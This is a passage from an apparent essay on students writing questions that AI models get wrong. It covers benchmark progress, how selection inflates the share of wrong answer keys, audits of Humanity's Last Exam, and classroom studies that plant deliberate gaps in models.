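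Bonacorsi (2026), in *The Impact of Language Models on Academic Evaluation*, describes a more careful version from the University of Bologna. One of his questions originally asked which practice gives the least biased estimate of how well a machine learning model performs. The rewritten version describes someone who compares many configurations by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest), picks the best one and reports its cross-validation score as the final result. Students must recognise that this score can be too optimistic. GPT-4's stated confidence fell from 94% to 73%.

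Bonacorsi had GPT-4 answer ten rewordings of each question to separate hard questions from unclear ones. His index multiplies the drop in confidence, the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and a measure of how widely the answers were spread across the options, which peaks when the spread is moderate. This question scores 0.21 × 0.90 × 0.72 = 0.136, above his threshold of 0.12.

Students could use the rewordings. If rewording a question changes the model's answer, they should reread the question for ambiguity. The index is less useful to them because it doesn't measure whether GPT-4 was right. A question that a model gets wrong in the same way all ten times would be ideal for an adversarial writer, but its answers have no spread, so it scores much like a trivial question.

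### How long a failure lasts

By late 2026, models had overcome several of the weaknesses that students found in 2025. The clearest case is the abstract puzzles in the George Mason categories, which drew on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In ARC, a solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the harder second set as of November 2026, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs these tests.

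A third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. The best score rose from 7.78% on 9 July 2026 to 99.95% on 2 September. Better models account for only part of this rise. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 did far better when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. But GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even without preserved reasoning, about eight times the July score.

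The strongest model has also largely closed the gap with people in spatial reasoning on flat images. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading systems with people and specialised programs on 55 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, against 95.8% for people. The other five systems scored between 79.3% and 89.1%, so a student using one of them could still find failures. In three dimensions, Astra scored 89.6% and people 94.1%. Predicting how a scene will change may be harder still. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) found that every model it tested scored far below people, but those were older models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

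Models' results on graphs are mixed. All six systems in Rasheed and colleagues' comparison beat the human score on ordinary documents and charts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that most models scored 100% when they only had to read one value from a simple chart, although Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 67.6%.

Specialist charts were much harder at first. For *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), professionals wrote 100 questions about charts from their own work, such as survival curves and wind-speed maps. Three other experts checked each question, and Garre and colleagues kept it only if at least one leading model failed it. They ran every question 20 times. In July 2026 the best model scored 45.0%. Surge AI's *Chartography* leaderboard now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 71% on the same 100 questions. The best model's failure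 rate therefore fell by about half within months, from 55% to 28.4%.

The remaining errors tend to involve precision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PlotGround*, asked 16 models to read values from real biology figures. The best model came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of questions and within 2% on 73.8%. Values between the marks on a logarithmic axis caused frequent errors. In one figure, the axis labels stopped at 4 and a bar clearly extended to 4.99, yet half the models answered exactly 4. These models were a generation older than GPT-6, so a student would need to check whether the weakness persists.

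Describing a figure in words still helps some models, as it did at Penn State. On the laboratory chemistry problems in *ChemArgus* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23.2% with the images and 29.8% when written descriptions replaced them. The descriptions improved Claude Opus 5's results on two measures and worsened them on a third.

Models also still have difficulty following a change through to all of its consequences. The GPT-6 models in *CivilCADBench* (2026) correctly answered 89.7% to 95.3% of questions about reading civil engineering drawings. But one design task required lengthening a steel bar in a bridge support from 3,430 to 5,042 mm and updating the other bars. GPT-6 Astra got several bars right but miscalculated one and left another unchanged, so its totals were wrong. This is a single example, but it resembles the multi-step problems that stayed difficult longest at Penn State, and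 an engineering student could check each step by hand.

The widest gap in Rasheed and colleagues' comparison was in microscopy and pathology. The best of the six systems scored 23.8%, compared with 57.1% for a specialised program and 82.0% for people. Models could often locate a cell nucleus in an image but had trouble identifying its type. For now, students may find it much easier to write questions that models get wrong in a histology course than in a logic course.

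Students' questions will probably stop defeating models sooner than experts' questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that improving models solve the easiest questions in a set first, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that sets curated by experts kept separating the leading models for longer than other sets of the same age. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a cycle that once took years and now takes months. A model that fails a question in September may be able to answer it by the end of term, so a teacher has to judge the question by the dated record of that failure and can't assume that last year's questions will work again.

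New questions have one advantage over published ones, which models may have been trained on. Mercor, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, extended an existing set of questions about scientific charts. GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the original set and 82.7% on the extended one, and several other models showed similar drops. Training on the published questions may explain the drops, although the new questions could also just be harder.

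### What a model has no way to find out

Models get some questions wrong, however well they reason, because they have no access to the facts. The number of these questions doesn't shrink in the same way as models improve, but there are fewer of them than there seem to be.

Very recent events are the weakest example. A model without a search tool has no information about events after its training ended. One George Mason prompt was to name the most exciting NFL game of the previous weekend, which is also a matter of opinion. A model that searches the web can find the scores once they are published, so the gap may last only hours. A search can also find obscure local information, such as a university's bus timetable or the history of a campus building, if it is online.

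A web search can't find unpublished knowledge, such as what a lecturer said in an unrecorded seminar or what went wrong during a class experiment. Suppose the ecology students tag 50 fish in a lake, and everyone on the boat sees ten of the tags fall off. A student later asks for an estimate of the fish population based on the class's catch. Classmates know to use 40 tags in the calculation, while a model that has only the published method will use 50.

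But answering this question mostly depends on having been on the boat. If a model replies that the answer depends on whether any tags fell off, that is a good reply, and a student who records it as a failure has learned little about the model's grasp of ecology. If the student adds the fact that tags were lost, the question becomes a fair test of reasoning, and the model has all the information required to solve it. The information also stops being private once the class puts its field notes in a shared folder, because a student can then give a model access to them.

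## Checking that the model is wrong

When a model's answer differs from a student's answer key, the key may be wrong, and this becomes more likely as models improve. The student has an incentive to blame the model, since the assignment is to write questions it answers incorrectly.

### How wrong keys accumulate

Suppose a class writes 1,000 questions and 100 of the answer keys are wrong. A model that answers 87% of questions correctly makes 117 mistakes on the 900 questions with correct keys. If its answer never matches a wrong key, the other 100 questions look like failures too. The class has 217 apparent failures, and in 100 of them (46%) the key is wrong.

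Only one key in ten was wrong to begin with. The share rises because students keep the questions on which the model's answer and the key differ. That removes most of the questions with right keys and none of those with wrong keys. Statisticians call this a selection effect. If e is the share of wrong keys and a is the model's accuracy, the share of apparent failures with a wrong key is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

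If 10% of keys are wrong, the result is 24% for a model that is right 65% of the time, roughly GPT-4's average in the EPFL study, and 79% for a model that is right 97% of the time.

This can affect a whole class even if nobody writes many questions. With the 87% model, a student who keeps writing questions until the model's answer differs from the key will write four or five on average. If 30 students do this and each submits their last question, about 14 of the submitted keys will be wrong.

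The table shows the share of apparent failures in which the answer key is wrong, under other assumptions. In the last column, the model's answer matches the key on half of the questions where the key is wrong.

| Model's accuracy | 5% of keys wrong | 10% of keys wrong | 20% of keys wrong | 10% of keys wrong, half of them matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 13% | 24% | 42% | 14% |
| 87% | 29% | 46% | 66% | 30% |
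| 97% | 64% | 79% | 89% | 65% |

The 10% is a guess, although existing exams give some idea of how common wrong keys are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, then reread every question on which at most one model had matched the answer key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 high-school questions and none among the 48 from a college test and a doctoral exam. This check would have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched. Students writing deliberately tricky questions for the first time probably make more mistakes than the people who set those exams.

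The model's answer will sometimes match a wrong answer key, because students and models can make the same mistake. This lowers the share of false failures, but it also hides real ones, because the student sees the model give the expected answer and moves on.

The calculation also treats the model's accuracy and the students' accuracy as unrelated, but students trying to defeat a model choose difficult material, on which they are also more likely to be wrong. If harder questions lower the model's accuracy from 87% to 65% but raise the share of wrong answer keys from 10% to 20%, the share of recorded failures that are false falls only from 46% to 42%.

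The class's results show only how often the model matched the students' answer keys, as with GPT-5's 87% at George Mason, so a teacher can't use them to measure the model's accuracy. If a model matches 87% of the keys and 10% of the keys are wrong, up to 10 of the 13 mismatches per 100 questions could be false failures. Unclear questions would add more false failures.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used this check on a large scale. Its makers invited specialists to write questions at the limits of their fields. Leading models tried each question first, and specialists could submit only those the models got wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, recorded about 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. After human review and later corrections, 2,500 questions remained.

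Even a low error rate among question writers could have left many wrong answer keys in the surviving set. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of them passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 16%. This is only an illustration, since some attempts may have been repeated tries at the same question.

The human reviewers were a weak second filter. Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. A specialist can spot a confusing question in that time, but will usually miss a mistake in a long derivation.

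The makers then paid people to report errors. According to an April 2025 update on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the makers removed every correctly reported error, along with questions that people could easily answer with a web search, and finalized the exam at 2,500 questions.

Many errors probably remained. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit that checked the biology and chemistry answers against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, so the figure is not based on experts' verdicts alone. An answer can also conflict with a published paper because the paper is wrong.

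Phan and colleagues give lower estimates than FutureHouse's 29%. In their own checks, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, so part of the difference from FutureHouse's figure comes from how much disagreement each check requires.

A broader audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. Experts examined all 2,500 questions, using models' answers as supporting evidence. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. These counts don't show how many keys were wrong, because some revised questions had a right key but a faulty written solution, and many uncertain ones were in fields such as the humanities and engineering, where the auditors often couldn't settle the answer.

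One of the wrong keys came from an author overthinking the question. It was about a technique for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The author asked what share of the draft to expect the second model to accept if the two models are identical. The key was "less than 1", because hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which the technique guarantees in theory. The original author might reply that the share does fall below 1 on real machines, but then they should have specified whether the question was about theory or hardware. Either way, a model that answered 1 didn't deserve to be marked wrong.

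Zhai and colleagues also measured how much the errors lowered models' scores. On the questions whose wording or answer key they revised, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and other models gained about 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the whole exam rose from 33.4% to 43.3%.

All seven models with listed results did better on these corrected questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. The selection effect would produce this pattern, because an easy question could get into the exam only if its key was wrong. Another possible reason is that models proposed some of the corrections, which may have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions. The full exam also still included the 689 uncertain questions, which may have lowered the overall scores.

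Wrong answer keys limit even a perfect model's score. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%. On the biology and chemistry questions, the limit would be about 71% by FutureHouse's figure. To score above the limit, a model would have to reproduce some of the wrong answers, perhaps after training on the published keys.

The models available at launch in January 2025 scored below 10%, so the limit hardly mattered. By August 2026, the best score for text-only questions on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was 55.5%. With 15.4% of answer keys wrong, false failures could make up about a third of the answers marked wrong for that model, and about three quarters for a model that scored 80%.

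In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's makers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, scoring 78% on reasoning questions and 58% on knowledge questions. The rise from 55.5% may come partly from better models and partly from better answer keys, but we can't separate these causes because the two scores cover different questions.

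### How well students judge a model's answer

Specialists wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but students are still learning their fields and may struggle to judge a fluent solution even when they know that it contains errors. *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes an exam question from a power engineering course at Georgia Tech in spring 2025. The 30 students received a solution by ChatGPT o1, then a recent model, and had to find, explain and correct all of its errors.

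The problem was about reactive power, which flows back and forth in an electrical circuit without doing useful work. The load's demand varies between −36 and 60 units, where a negative number means the load is supplying reactive power. The solver chooses an inductor, which is always connected, and a capacitor, which a switch can add. The aim is to minimize the largest amount of reactive power that the source has to supply or absorb.

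o1 chose components that cancel the reactive power exactly at the two ends of the range. This sounds sensible, but it leaves 48 units in the middle, when the load's demand is 12. The best design cancels it a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range, at −12 and 36, and the source never has to handle more than 24 units. o1 also misstated how much reactive power its own design left over, and it claimed that no better design was possible.

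| Errors found | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 11 | 37% |
| Two | 5 | 17% |
| One | 7 | 23% |
| None | 7 | 23% |

Correcting the solution was hard too. Eight students corrected everything, and another seven got the main quantities right. One student told the instructors that they had first solved the problem without looking at o1's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know what to do.

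In autumn 2023, students in the same course had examined a GPT-4 solution to a similar problem. The solution contained nearly a dozen significant errors, many of them obvious, and 21 of 28 students (75%) found all or nearly all of them. The two results don't measure the effect of a better model precisely, because the problems and the students were different. But the kind of error had clearly changed. GPT-4 used wrong formulas and was off by a factor of a thousand in one calculation, while o1 made mostly correct calculations towards the wrong goal. Soon after the spring course ended, OpenAI released o3, which solved both problems essentially correctly.

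This is one question in one course, and Talkington and Molzahn analysed the results only afterwards. The results are still a warning for adversarial question writing, because these students knew there were errors to find. Students who don't know whether an answer is wrong could miss even more.

The study doesn't measure the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer, which produces false failures. A teacher could test for this by giving students several model solutions, some entirely correct, without revealing how many contain errors. Students who find fault with the correct ones need more help before they can reliably judge whether the model has failed on their own questions.

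### Checking the key

The easiest precaution is for students to solve a question themselves before they show it to a model. Vicentini's *Redesigning Take-Home Assignments to Expose AI Limitations* describes such an assignment for undergraduates in a statistics course for economists at Northeastern University. The students solve a problem without AI and show their working. They then paste the problem into Claude and ChatGPT, and explain where each one went wrong and how the two errors differ. Vicentini marks both the solutions and the explanations.

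Vicentini designed the assignment after a semester in which about 85% of students submitted wrong answers that closely resembled the chatbots'. Most of them had probably used a chatbot, although the Georgia Tech student shows that people can make the same mistake on their own. Vicentini doesn't report whether the new version improved students' answers.

Here the teacher supplies the problem and already knows the right answer, so no one has to rely on a student's answer key. But the teacher has to check before each semester that the chatbots still fail. If a model improves between that check and the deadline and gets the problem right, the instructions will still require students to explain why its answer is wrong.

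Solving the question first takes only the student's time, but a student who repeats the same reasoning will usually repeat the same mistake, so it helps to test the answer in a different way. In the power problem, a student who had arrived at o1's design could have tried a slightly different one. Cancelling the reactive power at −30 and 54, instead of at −36 and 60, reduces the worst case from 48 units to 42. This proves that o1's design isn't the best, though it doesn't show which design is.

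For a factual question, the student can cite a source for the answer key, as the Maryland course required. A teaching assistant can usually check the citation in a few minutes without solving the question. But a source can support a general rule without showing that it applies to a particular case. A student who believed that argon never affects an equilibrium could cite a textbook sentence about inert gases that leaves out the condition of constant volume. The student should therefore quote the relevant passage and explain how the answer follows from it.

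In peer review, someone other than the author checks the question. In spring 2023, students in a computing course at Calvin University wrote their own exam. Each student wrote three questions with answers and explanations, then made two revisions to classmates' questions or keys. They tested ChatGPT only after the revisions, so its answers couldn't influence the reviewers.

Each student then drew one question at random from each unit of the course. They gave each question to ChatGPT word for word, tried to get a better answer, and graded the results for accuracy and usefulness. The random draw avoids the selection effect because it includes questions whether or not ChatGPT answers them incorrectly. If 10% of the answer keys were wrong, about 10% of the drawn questions would have wrong keys. Apparent failures among the drawn questions would still need checking.

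However, two revisions per student are too few to cover every question. A class of 30 would write 90 questions and make 60 revisions, so at least 30 questions would not be revised. The course page gives no results, so it is unclear how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

A reviewer who can see the key may accept it too easily. Asking classmates to answer the question without seeing the key or the model's answer is slower but gives stronger evidence. In the earlier example, 117 of the 217 apparent failures had right keys and 100 had wrong ones. If a classmate has a 70% chance of matching a right key and a 10% chance of matching a wrong one, about 82 of the questions with right keys would get a matching answer, compared with 10 of those with wrong keys. Among the questions with a matching answer, the share of wrong keys would be 11%, down from 46% among all 217.

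That drop depends on classmates not sharing the author's misconception. If their answers matched wrong answer keys 40% of the time, perhaps because the same lecture had misled everyone, the share would fall only to 33%. Teaching assistants or students from a later course may be better checkers for questions on commonly misunderstood topics.

When the blind answers don't match the key, the question may just be hard, like some of those that stumped everyone in the Maryland competition. The author then has to convince someone that the key is right by going through the solution.

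Repeated runs show whether the model fails consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts arranged in groups of four variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. A classmate who reruns a question and gets a right answer therefore hasn't shown that the original failure was false. Having a classmate rerun questions also makes it harder to pass off forged failures as real.

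Repeated runs can't prove that the key is right, because a correct model will disagree with a wrong key every time. But if several models repeatedly give the same answer and it isn't the student's, the student should check the key again before recording a failure. The models' agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, since models can share a misconception. If the answers vary, the question may be unclear, or the models may be guessing. Zhai and colleagues used models in a similar way. Experts could re-examine a question when several strong models all failed it, but they didn't treat agreement among models as proof.

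Rerunning a question on the model takes a minute or two, but collecting blind answers takes up classmates' time. If each of 30 students submits one question and three classmates answer it, every student answers three. At ten minutes per question, that is half an hour each and 15 hours for the class. A teaching assistant can then concentrate on the questions where few classmates' answers matched the key, and solve those in full.

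## Giving the model a gap on purpose

Checking is easier when the teacher has caused the failure. The teacher can invent rules that no model has seen, pick a weak model that can't carry out the harder procedures in the course, or instruct a more capable one to make a particular mistake. The teacher can also let the model answer correctly, then add an error before the student sees the answer.

### A number system in which letter case sets the sign

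Yang and colleagues combined invented rules with a weak model in a course on computer organization and assembly language at Queens College, part of the City University of New York. One of their questions gives students ten numbers in a new system:

| Uppercase | Value | Lowercase | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 3 | aabb | −3 |
| ABAB | 5 | abab | −5 |
| BABB | 11 | baba | −10 |
| BBBA | 14 | bbbb | −15 |
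| AAAA | 0 | aaaa | 0 |

Students have to work out the rules and explain them well enough for a model to convert numbers correctly.

A student could start by comparing AABB with BABB. Changing the first letter from A to B adds 8, the value of the first place in a four-digit binary number. If A is 0 and B is 1, AABB is 0011, or 3, and the other uppercase strings fit too.

The examples give aabb as −3, so lowercase letters just put a minus sign in front of the number. A student who expected two's complement, the form in which most computers store negative numbers, would write −3 as bbab. In two's complement, −3 comes from flipping every binary digit of 3 and adding one, so 0011 becomes 1101. Zero appears twice in the examples because it can be written with or without the minus sign.

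The explanation for the model can be short: A means 0, B means 1, read the letters as a binary number, and make it negative if they are lowercase. To check that the model understands the rules, the student could ask for the value of bbab. The right answer is −13, but a model that falls back on two's complement will give −3.

Truly arbitrary rules are harder to invent than they look. Another of Yang and colleagues' examples is a made-up processor instruction, SWAPADD R1, R2, R3, which swaps the values in the first two registers (small storage slots inside a processor), adds them and stores the sum in the third. The name reveals most of this, although Yang and colleagues argue that a model can't guess what the instruction does. A model that ignored the swap would also still get the sum right, because 2 + 5 and 5 + 2 are both 7. A meaningless name and a question about what R1 contains afterwards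 would make a better test.

Their second strategy uses long procedures instead of unfamiliar rules. In one question, students guide a model through rewriting the logical expression y = a(b + bc′), where c′ means "not c", so that every term contains all three variables. They first have the model multiply out the brackets to get ab + abc′. Since ab doesn't contain c, the next step is to multiply it by (c + c′), which is always true. That gives abc + abc′ + abc′, and deleting the duplicate leaves abc + abc′.

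Because this question contains no secret information, the gap exists only if the model goes wrong without guidance. The strategy therefore needs a weak model. Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already dated, and point out that weak models are also cheap.

### What a strong model can work out

The number system also needs a weak model. Socrates, the software Yang and colleagues built for the course, typically sends the model the question along with the student's explanation. The model therefore receives the ten examples, and the gap lasts only while it can't infer the rules from them.

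Strong models are now very good at learning invented rules from examples. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six languages for naming numbers. In one of them, 2022 is "kei kero keifti sei". Another puts the units before the tens, as German does, which gives "kei kero sei pa keifti". Li and Sproat showed two Claude models a few dozen examples from each language and asked them to name 500 other numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages.

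In the other two, Opus 4.8 disagreed with the answer key on some numbers, but the key was wrong. Li and Sproat had meant to give the number one a special word order, but a bug in their program gave it to every multiplier starting with the digit 1, such as 12 or 163. They had also accidentally left out examples that might have revealed this odd rule. So an invented system can also produce false failures if the teacher builds it incorrectly.

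Current models can also discover rules by experiment. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when the software preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

With a strong model, the teacher has to hide the examples. The software could send the model only the student's explanation and a new string to convert. The model could not then work out that lowercase means negative in this system unless the explanation said so. The student could still copy the examples into the explanation and leave the model to find the rule, so the teacher would have to forbid that. Doing so would drop part of Yang and colleagues' method, which had students write worked examples for the model. A student could also still show the examples to a different model.

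### How Socrates tests an explanation

Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, Socrates sends the same prompt several times and accepts the explanation if enough of the outputs, such as three out of five, are correct.

An explanation that works 80% of the time has a 94% chance of passing this test, and one that works 20% of the time has a 6% chance. But one that works half the time has a 50% chance. Requiring four correct outputs would cut that to 19%, but would also reject about a quarter of the explanations that work 80% of the time.

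Students try out their explanations on a web page and submit a final version. A separate grading program then runs that version, and the teacher can give the program test cases that students haven't seen. A language model compares each output with the correct answer and replies yes or no. Yang and colleagues compared three models' answers with manual marking. GPT-4o was the most accurate on three of the four assignments, but Gemini 1.0 Pro did much better on the one that covered Boolean algebra. GPT-4o cost $169.90, far more than the others.

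Yang and colleagues expect students to lose marks for an insufficient explanation if they merely translate the new system into a familiar one. But the automatic grader they describe checks only whether the model's output is right, so a person would have to grade the explanation.

### Better assignments and projects, but not exams

The new cohort completed four Socrates assignments, each before the regular assignments on the same topic. Yang and colleagues then compared the cohort's scores with those of earlier cohorts on coursework that hadn't changed. Each comparison included about 49 to 80 students from the new cohort and 133 to 237 from the earlier ones.

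Scores were higher on the regular assignments (p = 0.028) and on the programming projects (p = 0.018). Exam scores rose too, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.693). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. The evidence of any improvement is modest, because a common correction for making three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and the assignment and project results both narrowly miss it.

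It is even less certain that Socrates caused the improvement. The new cohort did four more assignments than the earlier students. Four ordinary problem sets on the same topics, done just before the regular assignments, might have helped as much. No group took the course at the same time without Socrates, so a stronger intake or a more generous marker could also have produced the same scores.

Students' use of AI outside the class is another possible cause. Chatbots can help with take-home assignments and projects but not with supervised exams, so wider use would produce roughly the pattern that Yang and colleagues found. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades from a large research university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with more of the writing and coding that AI can do,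 and the rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade.

Other studies found little or no such effect. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) separates the effects of ChatGPT's arrival from those of the pandemic and finds only small changes in grades, which depend on the method of analysis. Even its larger estimate rules out an average rise of more than 0.11 grade points in the most susceptible courses. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) reports no significant difference between cohorts in weekly assignment scores, although AI use changed a great deal. Those scores started high and had little room to rise, because students could resubmit until their programs passed every test.

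Outside AI use could therefore explain the Queens College results, but nobody has shown that it does. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that four assignments were too few to make a visible difference on exams that cover a wide range of skills. They may be right, but there is still no evidence of improvement on the tests where students were most likely to be working alone.

### A model that calls every algorithm O(n)

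In *LLMs Protégés*, Kucharavy, Vallez and Percia David (2025) instructed a model to make one particular mistake. Their students were taking a first-year introductory algorithms course as part of an economics and management degree at HES-SO Valais-Wallis, a Swiss university of applied sciences.

The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, a gap on computational complexity, which is how an algorithm's workload grows with the size of its input. They told it to describe the complexity of every algorithm as O(n), which means that doubling the input doubles the work.

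A student could notice this by asking about a program that lists a one-to-one meeting for every pair of people in a group. Fifteen people need 105 meetings and 30 people need 435. Doubling the group more than quadruples the work, so the right answer is O(n²), not O(n).

One wrong answer isn't enough to diagnose the gap, because the model may have misread the question. The student could then ask about binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of it. Doubling the list adds only about one step, so the model's answer of O(n) is wrong again, this time too high. Two errors in opposite directions suggest that the model gives the same answer whatever the algorithm. A student who asked only about reading through a list once would miss the gap, since O(n) is correct there.

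Students who chose to take part had a week to find a topic from the course that the model got wrong and send in a screenshot. All participants earned bonus points on the next midterm, and those who succeeded earned more. One of the four sample questions on the web page was "What are the complexity classes?", which pointed almost directly at the gap. Kucharavy and colleagues also accepted errors they hadn't planted, so a successful student may not have found the gap.

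Of the 75 students, five found a valid failure, three tried without success and 67 didn't take part. Grades ran from 1 to 6, with 4 as the pass mark. The researchers removed the bonus points and predicted each student's second midterm grade from the first, measuring both against the class average. They then estimated how much better each group did than the non-participants. They also combined the results with those of an earlier pilot, which had not found a significant effect alone.

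| Group | Students in main study | Gain in main study (95% interval) | Gain with pilot included (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a valid failure | 5 | 0.72 (0.11 to 1.34) | 0.60 (0.11 to 1.09) |
| Tried without success | 3 | 0.14 (−0.65 to 0.93) | −0.14 (−0.72 to 0.45) |

A gain of 0.72 points would be very large for a single exercise, but it is based on only five people. If one of them had scored a point lower, the estimate would have dropped by about 0.2.

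### Did the exercise help, or did better students solve it?

The five students differed from the others because they chose to take part and then succeeded. Students who already understood the algorithms material were more likely to spot the model's error and to do well in the midterm even without the exercise. Controlling for the first midterm removes some of this problem, but it doesn't account for students who began working harder afterwards.

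Kucharavy and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this possibility. The successful students improved across the whole midterm, and complexity was worth only 0.59 points. The researchers argue that if the exercise had simply picked out students who understood complexity, the advantage would have been limited to that topic. They suggest that students revised the entire course while searching for the gap. That could have happened, but students who were studying the whole course hard anyway would show the same broad improvement.

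The second reason is that students who tried and failed didn't improve, which suggests that motivation alone wasn't responsible. The main study can't support this with only three such students, because the interval for their gain reaches 0.93 and includes 0.72. Adding the pilot sharpens the contrast, but the two groups differed in what they knew as well as in what the exercise did for them, so the contrast does little to show whether better preparation explains the result.

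The marking may also have favoured the successful students. The instructor who received their screenshots also graded the midterms, which asked for open-ended solutions. Kucharavy and colleagues reply that they had fixed the criteria in advance and announced them to students. This limits bias, but the marker still has to judge whether each answer meets the criteria. Removing the names from the scripts, or asking a colleague to mark them, would have been a simple safeguard.

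The study's boldest claim is that full adoption would cut the failure rate on the second midterm from 28% to 8%, or from 21 students to six in a class of 75. The projection applies the gain of the five students who succeeded to the whole class, including the 67 who never opened a conversation with the model.

The estimated gain of 0.72 is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.34. If grades followed a bell curve with the class's average of 4.35 and standard deviation of 0.85, about 34% of students would fail, somewhat more than actually did. Adding 0.72 to every grade would reduce this to 10%, while adding 0.11 would reduce it only to 29% and adding 1.34 would reduce it to 2%. So even if the exercise caused the whole gain, the data are compatible with anything from little change in failures to almost none remaining.

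Some students would also take part without finding the gap. If five in eight found it, as in the main study, and only they benefited, the projected failure rate would be about 16%, not 8%. Even this figure assumes that students at risk of failing would find the gap as often as the volunteers did, which seems unlikely.

Participation was low. In informal interviews, unsuccessful students mentioned assuming that a chatbot knew the material better than they did, so looking for errors seemed futile. A teacher could partly address this by telling students that the model contains at least one planted error and running a practice round with an easy one.

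### When the model doesn't stay ignorant

Telling a model to make mistakes doesn't remove its knowledge, which can still show in its answers. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied models that played young pupils so that teachers could practise on them. One simulated pupil was supposed to struggle with subtraction but sometimes solved problems using methods the pupil wasn't supposed to know.

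Xu and colleagues repeated the questions that had made the model step out of its role in earlier conversations. GPT-5.3-chat did so again in 61.7% of the subtraction cases when it received only the question, and in 88.3% when it also received the conversation leading up to it. In a science exercise, the share rose from 21.6% to 37.3%. These figures don't measure how often a typical conversation fails, because the researchers chose cases that had already gone wrong. But they suggest that a teacher should test a gap over a long conversation rather than with a single question. More capable models generally stayed in the role better, but setting GPT-5.5 to reason longer made it slightly worse in conversations.

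Students who have to correct the model face a different problem, because the model may recover for reasons unrelated to their teaching. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had models play a student who had made a mistake. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 63 for 82 − 25 instead of 57. The researchers then gave the model one of three kinds of feedback: advice about the misconception behind the mistake, advice about an unrelated misconception, or a bare statement that the answer was wrong.

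A real pupil should benefit mainly from relevant advice. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself 91% of the time after relevant advice, 89% after irrelevant advice and 73% after being told only that it was wrong. Irrelevant advice also helped the other six models about as much as relevant advice did. A student's success in "teaching" one of these models would therefore be almost no evidence of how good the explanation was.

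These models were given only the wrong answer they were supposed to have produced, not the misconception behind it, so an explicit false rule like HES-SO's might hold up better. Do and colleagues also got models to respond more selectively by training them. Without such training, a teacher can at least run a control before the exercise by sending the model an irrelevant explanation. If the model succeeds anyway, the exercise can't distinguish good teaching from bad.

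Changing the model itself may produce a steadier gap. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used machine unlearning, which is extra training that suppresses chosen knowledge by altering the model's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. Their version of Mistral-7B normally answered about 85% of multiple-choice questions on Python programming correctly. After it unlearned 40% of the questions on the chosen topics, its accuracy on other questions about those topics fell below 50%. Unlearning takes more technical skill than writing an instruction, and Song and colleagues tested the result with an AI coach, not with human students.

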